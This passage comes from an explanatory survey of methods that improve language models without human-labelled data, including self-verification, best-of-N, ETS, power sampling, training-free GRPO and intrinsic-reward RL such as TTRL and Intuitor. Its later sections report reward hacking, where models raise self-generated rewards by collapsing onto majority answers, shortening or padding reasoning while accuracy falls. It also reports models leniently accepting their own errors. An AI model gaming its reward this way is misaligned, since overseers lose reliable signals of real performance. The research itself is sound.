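A model's score for an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of "True" and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence without any training. If models overrate right and wrong answers by similar amounts, however, this change will improve calibration more than it improves the choice of the best rollout.

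*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also finds a strong bias towards "yes" when a model checks its own answers. The bias appeared weaker when the researchers presented wrong answers as another candidate's. The model then replaced 75% of the plausible ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. The comparison with its own answers is not quite even, because the model had probably answered most of these questions correctly the first time and so already had a better answer.

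Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, distinguished models' leniency towards errors in general from leniency towards their own errors. Six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them.

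Jin and colleagues found that a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A judge that would accept half of another model's errors would therefore accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end. The overall acceptance rate should not be applied to other subjects, because five of the models had rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. The preference for a model's own errors is more worrying for self-assessed rewards, because it appeared in all six models even though the judges could not see which model had written each answer.

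Asking the model to solve the problem again did not fix this. When Jin and colleagues hid the original wrong answer and asked for a new one, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79.0% of the time. They got better results by having the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the original answer from an alternative, then check the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones.

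## Improving answers while the model's weights stay fixed

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both make good answers more likely, but only reinforcement learning changes the policy. The two are closely related because the policy that reinforcement learning is meant to produce has a known formula, and sampling from a frozen model can approximate that policy.

### The distribution that reinforcement learning aims at

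RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and strengthens the preference for high rewards.

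Suppose the policy answers the bakery question with 75 a quarter of the time, 84 half the time, and something else the remaining quarter. Only 75 earns a reward of 1.

| | 75 (correct) | 84 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Target with β = 1 | 47.5% | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| Target with β = 0.5 | 71.1% | 19.3% | 9.6% |
| Target with β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

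Best-of-N gets a similar result by sampling N answers and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. With a perfect verifier, the best of four samples is correct 68% of the time, close to the target for $\beta = 0.5$, and the best of 16 is correct 99% of the time. A softer version samples N answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. It approaches the target distribution as N grows and becomes best-of-N as $\beta$ approaches zero.

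The formula can't correct a wrong reward. If the verifier rewards the wrong answer, 84, instead of 75, the target distribution for β = 0.1 puts over 99.9% of the probability on 84. An answer with zero probability under the starting model also stays at zero, whatever its reward.

### Guiding an answer part by part

Best-of-N chooses among finished answers, whereas *ETS* (Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the reweighting while the model is still writing. The "energy" here is the average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ over possible completions of a partial answer, not electricity use.

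For an ordinary language model, the method works like this:

1. The model writes several candidate versions of the next block of text.
2. It completes each candidate a few times, and a program extracts the final answers.
3. Each completion gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The method computes each candidate's energy from these rewards and picks a candidate at random, with chances proportional to energy.
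5. The model continues from the chosen block, and the process repeats.

In one worked example, ETS uses a model called LLaDA to solve a word problem about the profit from renovating a house. At the first step, the majority answer was 70,000. None of the first candidate's three completions gave that answer, so its energy was 1. Two of the second candidate's three completions did, so with β = 0.1 its energy was $(e^{10} + e^{10} + 1)/3$, or about 14,685. ETS was therefore nearly 15,000 times more likely to choose the second candidate than the first.

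This process has no answer key, so it uses the majority vote as a substitute for correctness. Li and colleagues tested other rewards with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where ordinary sampling scored 89.4%. Rewards based on three measures of the model's confidence scored between 88.7% and 89.5%, practically the same as ordinary sampling. The majority vote scored 94.2%, and using the true answers would have given 97.6%. Best-of-N with the same vote reached 94.1%, so nearly all of the gain on these problems came from the vote rather than the step-by-step guidance.

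The guidance helped more elsewhere. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks.

| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.0% | 34.3% | 58.5% | 1× |
| Best-of-N | 65.2% | 38.9% | 67.1% | 5.2× |
| ETS | 72.4% | 38.4% | 71.3% | 7.4× |
| After GRPO training | 69.2% | 37.9% | 65.9% | 1× |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that ETS surpasses reinforcement learning is too strong for this table. Their GRPO policy had only 205 training steps, all on mathematics, so it is a weak baseline in science and programming. They also chose different settings for each benchmark and reported the best accuracy within a time limit, which favours the sampling methods. And they capped answers at 512 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, ETS lost its lead over GRPO on MATH500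 and most of its lead over best-of-N. GRPO scored 77.0%, ETS 76.8% and best-of-N 76.2%.

The running times also understate the computation required, because graphics processors can generate many completions at once. On MATH500, ETS took about 10 times as long as ordinary sampling but generated up to 115 times as many tokens.

### Sharpening without a reward

Some methods drop the vote as well and use only the policy's own probabilities. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha$, usually 4, and samples from the resulting distribution. This is a special case of the target above, because a reward of $\beta(\alpha - 1)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ turns the formula into $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$ (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*).

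Raising probabilities to a power is a form of *sharpening*, concentrating a model's probability on the answers that are already most likely. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, a power of 4 changes them to about 89%, 5.6% and 5.6%. This helps if the first answer is correct. In the bakery example, the most likely answer is 84, which is wrong, so sharpening would make the policy give that answer more often.

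The algorithm starts from a draft, rewrites it from a random point onwards, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. On MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO training on similar problems. Most of this improvement did not require search, however. Lowering the *temperature*, a standard setting, makes each next-token choice more predictable, and this alone raised accuracy to 69.0%.

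Talwar and colleagues doubt that the power distribution explains the rest. With Qwen2.5-7B, an efficient power sampler scored 70.6% on MATH500, while a cruder method that repeatedly copied the four most probable of 16 partial answers scored 70.0%. When they trained models to match the power distribution more closely, the untuned Qwen model began giving very short answers, because a shorter text usually has a higher total probability. The instruction-tuned version improved, scoring 78.4% compared with 75.4% from low-temperature sampling. Sharpening seems to work best on a model that already suits the task.

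These methods can imitate reinforcement learning as well as they do partly because reinforcement learning also does a lot of sharpening. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) finds that GRPO makes a model reliable on problems it previously solved only occasionally, without enlarging the set of problems it can solve. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports smaller gains from power sampling on a model already trained with GRPO, as one would expect if both have the same effect.

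### Training-Free GRPO

Another way to shift a frozen model's answers is to put advice in its prompt. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by a team at Tencent's Youtu Lab, keeps the outer loop of GRPO but replaces the weight update with an edit to a list of written lessons:

1. The model answers each practice problem several times, with the current lessons in its prompt. The list starts empty.
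2. A program marks each rollout against the reference answer. The method skips groups in which every rollout gets the same mark, just as GRPO learns nothing from them.
3. The model summarises each remaining rollout, with the mark and the correct answer in view.
4. It compares the summaries, explains why some rollouts succeeded and others failed, and proposes lessons to add, change or delete.
5. It combines the proposals from all the problems into a revised list, in which no lesson may exceed 32 words.
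6. The revised list goes into the prompts for the next round, and later into the prompts for new problems.

The explanation in step 4 replaces GRPO's numerical advantage. The comparison with reinforcement learning is looser here than for ETS, because no formula connects the lessons to the reweighted target. The lessons improve the answers only if the model generates sensible ones and then follows them.

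For mathematics, the team ran three rounds on 100 problems from the DAPO collection, with groups of five, and spent about $18 on API fees. This produced 48 lessons. One is to check that a point found in a geometry problem lies on the segment and not on its extension. In a test problem about two rectangles, the model without lessons put one rectangle on the wrong side of a line and gave a length of about 106.9. With the lessons, it derived two possible lengths, 104 and 294, rejected 294 because the segment was only 107 long, and correctly answered 104.

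The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model that could run code while solving problems. Scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written by the model without any practice | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Learned without reference answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Learned from one rollout per problem | 80.4% | 69.3% |
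| Full method, with reference answers | 82.7% | 73.3% |

The runs without reference answers matter most for the claim that self-assessment can replace human data. In these runs, the model had to judge which rollouts were right by looking for agreement among them and reflecting on their reasoning. The gain fell from 2.7 points to 0.7 on the 2024 problems and from 5.4 to 1.0 on the 2025 problems. Roughly three quarters or more of the improvement therefore depended on the answer key, though the paper describes the result as robustness to missing answers. Each competition had 30 problems, so the remaining gain was about a quarter of a problem.

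The method uses very little human-checked data, and its 100 reference answers are far cheaper to obtain than the 17,000 in the full DAPO collection. This supports the claim that it needs fewer reference answers, but not that it needs none.

The web-search results are similar but weaker. On the full WebWalkerQA benchmark, which asks questions about the contents of websites, lessons learned with reference answers raised DeepSeek's pass@1 from 63.2% to 67.8%. The team tested the version without reference answers on only 51 questions. On those, pass@1 was 66.7% both without lessons and with lessons learned without reference answers, and 68.6% with lessons learned with them. The share of questions the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 74.5% to 78.4% with both versions.

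On the same 51 questions, the lessons reduced the score of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, from 27.5% to 25.5%. The paper suggests that a model has to be capable enough to benefit from its own experience. This is plausible, but the drop is a difference of one question, as is the full method's gain for DeepSeek. In mathematics, the lessons helped two smaller models, including Qwen3-32B, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 33.5%.

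The paper also claims that the method outperforms fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters. One of these, ReTool, scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek scored 80.0% on the same problems without any lessons, so this comparison mostly shows that the larger model was already better. Reinforcement learning had raised the score of ReTool's base model by 37.4 points, from 29.6%, whereas the lessons added 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size and starting score.

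Other studies differ on how much written experience can help. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) keeps the problem-solving model frozen but uses GRPO to train a separate model that writes its guidance. The study found that the prompts and format were not enough without this training. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), by contrast, a model playing the text game *Detective* did much better with earlier experience of the game in its prompt, while GRPO produced little lasting improvement. Lessons may be most useful when a task depends on facts the model could not have known, such as the layout of a particular game.

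### Making an untuned model helpful and harmless

It is hard to judge by majority vote whether an answer is helpful and harmless, so researchers have tried other kinds of prompts and searches.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, which shows an untuned model a few sample questions with answers written in the style of a good assistant. With three examples, which take up about 1,000 tokens, the untuned Mistral-7B averaged a score of 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the official instruction-tuned version. The study concluded that fine-tuning and RLHF may matter less than people had believed when the underlying model is strong. However, the Mistral comparison doesn't test RLHF, because the official version was trained to imitate sample answers. In RAIN, a search method also from 2023, a frozen model judged its own partial answer and went back to try a different continuation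 if it rated the answer poorly.

A follow-up study, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), compared URIAL with fine-tuned versions of the same models on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation. Fine-tuning was almost always better, with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B among the few exceptions. The study also found that untuned models could already follow instructions with suitable sampling settings and no examples, so the examples may contribute less than they first seemed to.

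The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. Karan and Du tested power sampling on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling won 8.6% of comparisons against GPT-4-turbo, while a version of the model trained with GRPO won 7.6%. But that version was trained on mathematics, so the result doesn't show how power sampling compares with RLHF.

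*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) is more informative about where good behaviour comes from. It uses a small helper model to guide a larger one as it writes. With a helper trained by RLHF, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.4% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. Replacing that helper with an untuned one of the same size lowered the refusal rate to 69.4%, and lowered it by 26 to 40 points on three other test sets. Even the untuned helper raised refusals by roughly 25 to 52 points, so the search itself accounted for much of the increase. The rest came from the human preference data used to train the RLHF helper.

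Other recent work relies on preference data more openly. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) examines when a system can use preference data alone to learn a reward good enough to select answers from a frozen model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives its score from a version of RLHF that learns separate models of helpfulness and harm, and it calls RLHF-style fine-tuning "the canonical baseline". Both approaches avoid weight updates but still need someone to judge which answers are better. The 2024 study remains the most direct test of whether a prompt can replace the training, and its results favour training.

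### What a frozen model can and cannot gain

All these methods need a model that can already produce a good answer. If a correct rollout has one chance in a million, 50 samples will contain one about 0.005% of the time, so even a perfect verifier will almost always have no correct rollout to select. Lessons can change which rollouts are likely, but the model still has to generate each rollout from what it knows and what the prompt contains.

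Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, if the findings of *Is it RL or Data?* hold more widely. But it stores its gains in the weights, so the trained policy can use them with ordinary sampling, while a frozen model loses its gains without the extra prompt or search. DeepSeek returns to 80.0% and 67.9% on the two AIME sets without its 48 lessons, and Qwen3-8B returns to 60.0% on MATH500 without ETS.

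Keeping the weights fixed can be an advantage for someone who needs one model for several jobs. After training in mathematics, ReTool scored 18.3% on WebWalkerQA, compared with 31.9% for the model it started from. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* avoids such losses by giving DeepSeek one list of lessons for mathematics and another for web searches. The user has to know which list a question needs, and the model has to process that list every time.

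Making these gains permanent requires training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to reproduce the results of power sampling. The trained model often does about as well with ordinary sampling as the original did with power sampling. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* does the same for experience supplied in a prompt, training the model to act as though that experience were still there.

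## Training a model on its own agreement and confidence

Majority votes and confidence scores can choose an answer from a frozen model, and they can also supply the rewards in GRPO, so that the policy learns from its own rollouts without reference answers. A reward based on the policy's own agreement or confidence is an *intrinsic reward*. Training on intrinsic rewards is the most ambitious way to replace human-checked data, because people only have to collect the questions.

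### Replacing the reference answer inside GRPO

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats the policy's most common answer as the reference answer. Rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The rest of GRPO stays the same. The name refers to training on the test questions without their answers, though the same reward also works on ordinary training questions.

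In the earlier majority-voting example, the correct answer to the bakery question, 75, won with three of the eight rollouts. GRPO would give those three an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five about −0.77, the same as with an answer key. If the policy had instead answered 84 three times, 75 twice, and 93, 65 and 63 once each, the three rollouts ending in 84 would have received about +1.29 and the two correct ones about −0.77.

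Even a mistaken vote produces some correct rewards. In that second case, the rollouts ending in 93, 65 and 63 still correctly get 0. If the policy gave 84 three times and five other wrong answers, five of its eight rewards would be correct. This protects a weak policy whose errors are scattered, but the protection disappears as the policy becomes more consistent.

Intuitor, a method by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty as the reward, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities are from uniform. Suppose four rollouts for the bakery question have these scores:

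| Final answer | Self-certainty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (correct) | 18.0 | 0 |
| 84 | 18.6 | +1.60 |
| 93 | 17.6 | −1.07 |
| 65 | 17.8 | −0.53 |

The policy wrote the rollout ending in 84 most confidently, so training makes that rollout more likely.

Intuitor doesn't have to extract a final answer, so it can be used on program code, where votes are hard to count. But its scores almost never tie, so GRPO reinforces some rollouts over others in nearly every group, however small the differences. Under TTRL, a group whose rollouts all agree provides no training signal.

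### The evidence for parity with labelled training

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They compared Intuitor with two versions of GRPO, one using reference answers and the other using the majority vote. Each update used 128 problems, with seven rollouts per problem. LiveCodeBench tests competitive programming, and CRUXEval-O asks for the output of a given program.

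| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO, reference answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO, majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, training on the majority vote worked as well as training on the reference answers. Intuitor improved about three quarters as much as the labelled run there. It did better than the labelled run on both programming tests, even though it had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole rollout, rather than only its final answer, teaches habits that carry over to other subjects.

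The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved more, but its results are harder to interpret. It scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, 71.1% after Intuitor and 74.7% after GRPO with reference answers. The untrained model often produced repetitive text, so learning to write a coherent answer must account for much of this improvement. The model must also have known some arithmetic already, because it couldn't have learned it from its own confidence.

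*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, again with training on MATH. The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | TTRL | Intuitor | GRPO, reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 27.1% | 24.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 35.6% | 34.5% | 36.1% |
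| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.7% | 43.5% | 43.8% |

TTRL achieved 83% of the improvement from training with labels for Llama and at least 96% for the two Qwen models. This strongly supports the claim that a policy's own agreement can replace an answer key, at least for a while. However, these scores come from the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) that did best on validation questions during each run. The choice of checkpoint matters a great deal, and it requires reference answers even though the reward doesn't.

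### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what a policy learns from a majority-vote reward. The group includes people who developed TTRL. They start from the target distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Rollouts with the majority answer have a reward of 1 and the others have 0, so if the majority answer's share of the probability is $p_k$, an ideal update changes it to

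$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p_k)}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$ in each round.

A majority answer that starts with a share of 0.40 has odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by $e$ (about 2.72), the factor for $\beta = 1$, raises the odds to 1.81 and the share to 0.64. The last column shows the correct answer's share if it starts at 0.30 and the majority is wrong.

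| Round | Share of the majority answer | Share of the correct answer, if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The majority answer gains at the same speed whether or not it is correct, because correctness doesn't appear in the formula.

Average accuracy can still rise. If the policy faces one question whose most common answer is correct, with a starting probability of 0.40, and another whose most common answer is wrong, like the one in the table, its average accuracy grows from 35% to 48% in three rounds because the gain on the first question outweighs the loss on the second. This explains how training with intrinsic rewards can match training with an answer key early on without giving the policy any new information about mathematics.

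The theorem says that repeating this process moves the share of the majority answer to 1, under two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same from round to round. With enough rollouts, the vote will reliably pick the policy's most probable answer.
- Every update makes at least some minimum amount of progress towards the ideal.

The final policy gives only the original majority answer and keeps the different ways of reaching it in their original proportions. Near the end, each ideal round multiplies the remaining probability of other answers by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when $\beta = 1$.

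Real updates move the policy only part of the way to the ideal. He et al. trained on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. Ideal updates with $\beta = 1$ would have produced the same rise in about eight rounds. The majority answer never changed on any of the four problems, and its share ended above 98% on all of them.

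The formula also starts each new round from the current policy. If a penalty tied the policy to the original model throughout, as in RLHF, the ideal share with $\beta = 1$ would stop at 0.64. In practice, researchers use much weaker penalties. He and colleagues tried $\beta = 0.005$, for which the multiplier is $e^{200}$. GRPO rescales the rewards, so its $\beta$ isn't exactly comparable with the one in the formula, but a penalty this weak would hardly restrain the policy. In their experiments it delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

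### Why sharpening alone does not explain the collapse

If the theorem's assumptions held for every question, training would make the policy always give the answer it originally gave most often. A single rollout would then be as accurate as the original majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single original rollout, and accuracy would stay at that level.

If a policy falls below its starting accuracy, some of its majority answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong, which the first assumption rules out. He et al. tested this assumption on isolated problems with 1,024 rollouts. An ordinary run uses eight rollouts and trains the same weights on thousands of problems, so an update that strengthens an error on one problem can change the answers to others.

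The theorem also covers only majority voting. He et al. sketch a similar argument for several confidence rewards but say self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because a rollout can score highly on self-certainty without being probable. Their conclusion that all intrinsic methods lead to sharpening therefore depends partly on experiments.

### Early success, then collapse

For their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 DAPO problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with reference answers. They tested both models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and on AMC 2023, another American competition. The majority-vote run matched or beat the labelled run at first, but its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, so the reward alone would not have revealed the decline. This is a clear case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without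 improving what it was meant to measure.

They varied four settings to see whether better tuning would prevent this:

- **Updates per batch.** Making 64 small updates from each batch of rollouts caused a collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates relied on votes from an outdated policy. One update per batch was the most stable.
- **Number of rollouts.** With 32 rollouts per problem, the policy collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted for the full pass through the data. More rollouts make the vote more reliable but also strengthen the push towards the majority.
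- **Temperature.** Less random sampling made training less stable. More random sampling delayed the decline but lowered the peak.
- **KL penalty.** The penalty had little effect.

Some of these settings delayed the collapse considerably, but training still collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps even with the most stable ones. In an extreme test, the researchers made 1,024 updates using the rewards from a single set of votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on all three competitions dropped to zero.

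Other intrinsic rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a rollout led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the total. Two rewards for low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) led the policy to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Self-certainty, by contrast, stayed stable for the whole pass through the data but improved accuracy very little.

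He and colleagues also used one of the entropy rewards to train a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In two cases it changed a wrong answer to a correct one, and in one case it did the reverse, for a net gain of one correct answer.

Reinforcing a wrong answer sometimes helped on other problems. After the researchers trained the model on six problems where the most rewarded rollout was usually wrong, it corrected its answers to two problems outside the training set. This is limited evidence of general improvement, because the model had also corrected its answers to those two problems in the 25-problem experiment. Those answers may simply have been easy to change.

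### Why small training sets are safer

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with every set of 512 or more. They repeated the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result. The threshold must lie between 128 and 512 for this model and these settings.

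Repetition doesn't explain the collapse, because in 600 steps the model goes through the smallest set 600 times and the largest only slightly more than once. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model locally: it memorises answers to a few problems, and its general behaviour stays much the same. Consistent with this, after 600 steps the KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large for the policy trained on 512 problems as for the one trained on 32.

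Training on small sets was stable even when the majority votes were wrong. The researchers chose 32 problems on which the original model had a clear but incorrect majority answer. Training made the model more confident in these errors, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. Correct answers to the training problems can't have caused the improvement, because there were almost none.

These findings support the original use of TTRL, in which a model adapts to a small set of test questions. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, accuracy improved on those questions and on AIME 2024, and then held steady. The findings give much less support for replacing the answer key of a general training set. *DAPO* used 17,000 problems, and this evidence suggests that a model trained on them long enough with its own votes would collapse.

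### How much of the early gain is formatting

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on MATH, using self-certainty and two entropy measures as rewards. The table shows the self-certainty results for Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version.

| Training step | Untuned, MATH500 | Untuned, GSM8K | Instruction-tuned, MATH500 | Instruction-tuned, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
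| 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 75.6% | 59.1% | 80.2% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 70.1% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% | 49.6% | 74.5% |

The untuned model improved for about 20 steps and then declined, while the instruction-tuned model got worse almost from the start. Self-certainty was stable in experiments by He and colleagues, so its stability evidently depends on the model, data and settings.

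The untuned model's early gain came mostly from answering in the required format. Before training, it gave 291 correct answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were outside the answer box where the marking program looked. After 20 steps, it gave 289 correct answers and only one was outside the box. The score went up because the program could read more of the answers, while the number of problems solved stayed practically the same. By step 40, the number of correct answers had fallen to 261. (The paper gives 235, but its detailed counts show that it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

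In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder of a long polynomial after division by $x^2 - 1$. Before training, it found the correct remainder, $-13x + 3$, but kept checking and rephrasing it until it hit the length limit. After 40 steps of training with an entropy reward, it gave the same answer concisely. After 80 steps, it rushed through the final addition and incorrectly answered $-5x + 3$. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became less common as training went on, and they argue that training first removes excessive checking and then removes checking the model needs.

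If an intrinsic reward mainly teaches a model to finish its answers and put them in a box, it replaces little human data, because a few demonstrations or a higher length limit might have produced much of the same improvement. Instruction tuning had already taught the other model these habits, which would explain why it had nothing to gain.

However, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, was still improving on MATH500 at step 80. By then, its accuracy had risen from 53.2% to 67.0% with self-certainty as the reward. With one of the entropy rewards, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over the same period, but its score on the harder AIME 2025 problems fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

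### The same pattern in programming

Intrinsic rewards would be useful in programming because good test suites take work to write. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming tasks in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 competition problems and compared the results with GRPO, which ran each program against test cases.

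On LiveCodeBench, GRPO reached 15.4% after 100 steps. The best of the four confidence rewards did slightly better early on, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but none of the four kept improving. The self-certainty run had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. When the researchers allowed longer answers, GRPO scored 17.9% at step 80 and the best confidence reward 14.7%.

The answers also became much shorter, because the policy had learned to raise its confidence by reasoning less. They averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100, they averaged between 731 and 1,049 tokens with the confidence rewards and about 5,300 with GRPO.

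Zhao and colleagues observed the opposite in mathematics, where Intuitor made Qwen2.5-3B's answers longer. The code model's answers were very long to begin with and so had more room to shrink, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, rewarding self-certainty doesn't reliably encourage careful reasoning.

In the code study, starting with intrinsic rewards and switching to test cases later had no significant advantage over using GRPO from the start. Jin and colleagues recommend obtaining verifiable rewards where possible, and otherwise using intrinsic rewards only for a short early phase.

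### Whether the gains depend on the model family

Many of the positive results come from Qwen models. To compare model families, He and colleagues trained seven models with majority-vote rewards and recorded the step at which each one collapsed. They defined collapse as fewer than 1% of the voted rewards agreeing with those from the answer key. They also trained each model with rewards from the answer key.

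| Model | Step of collapse with majority vote | AIME 2024 gain from labelled training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 points |

The Qwen models lasted at least four times as long as the other two. The models that benefited most from reference answers also lasted longest without them. Intrinsic rewards therefore seem to work best on models that already suit the task.

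He and colleagues propose the collapse step as an efficient way to predict which models will benefit from reinforcement learning, and say it needs no reference answers. The training needs none, but they define collapse by comparing the voted rewards with the answer key. The test would need a different sign of collapse to work without labels.

A model's earlier training matters as well as its family. Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were almost entirely wrong by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is the same size but had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and more than 80% of its rewards were correct throughout the run. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with verifiable rewards, so this stability comes partly from the reference answers used in that earlier training. The same distilled model collapsed in the code study, which used confidence rewards instead of votes.

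Results outside the Qwen family are mixed. Zhao and colleagues report substantial gains from Intuitor on Llama and OLMo models. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, Intuitor raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 0.2 points, while TTRL raised it by 2.4. That model was instruction-tuned, so the small gain from Intuitor may be due more to the tuning than to the model family. The benefits probably depend heavily on the starting model, but these experiments can't separate the effects of family, size and earlier training.

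### Selective internal feedback

Lu and colleagues propose a remedy called selective internal feedback (SIF), which still uses self-certainty but sets stricter conditions for rewarding a rollout. It addresses cases where a policy's extreme certainty about a few tokens can raise the average score of a rollout that is otherwise less certain than its competitors.

SIF works in four steps:

1. It computes self-certainty for every token in a rollout and sorts the scores from highest to lowest.
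2. It averages the scores in ten windows spread across this ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least certain. It leaves out rollouts that are too short, with a minimum of 550 tokens in one of the experiments.
3. It compares every pair of rollouts for the same question. A rollout beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
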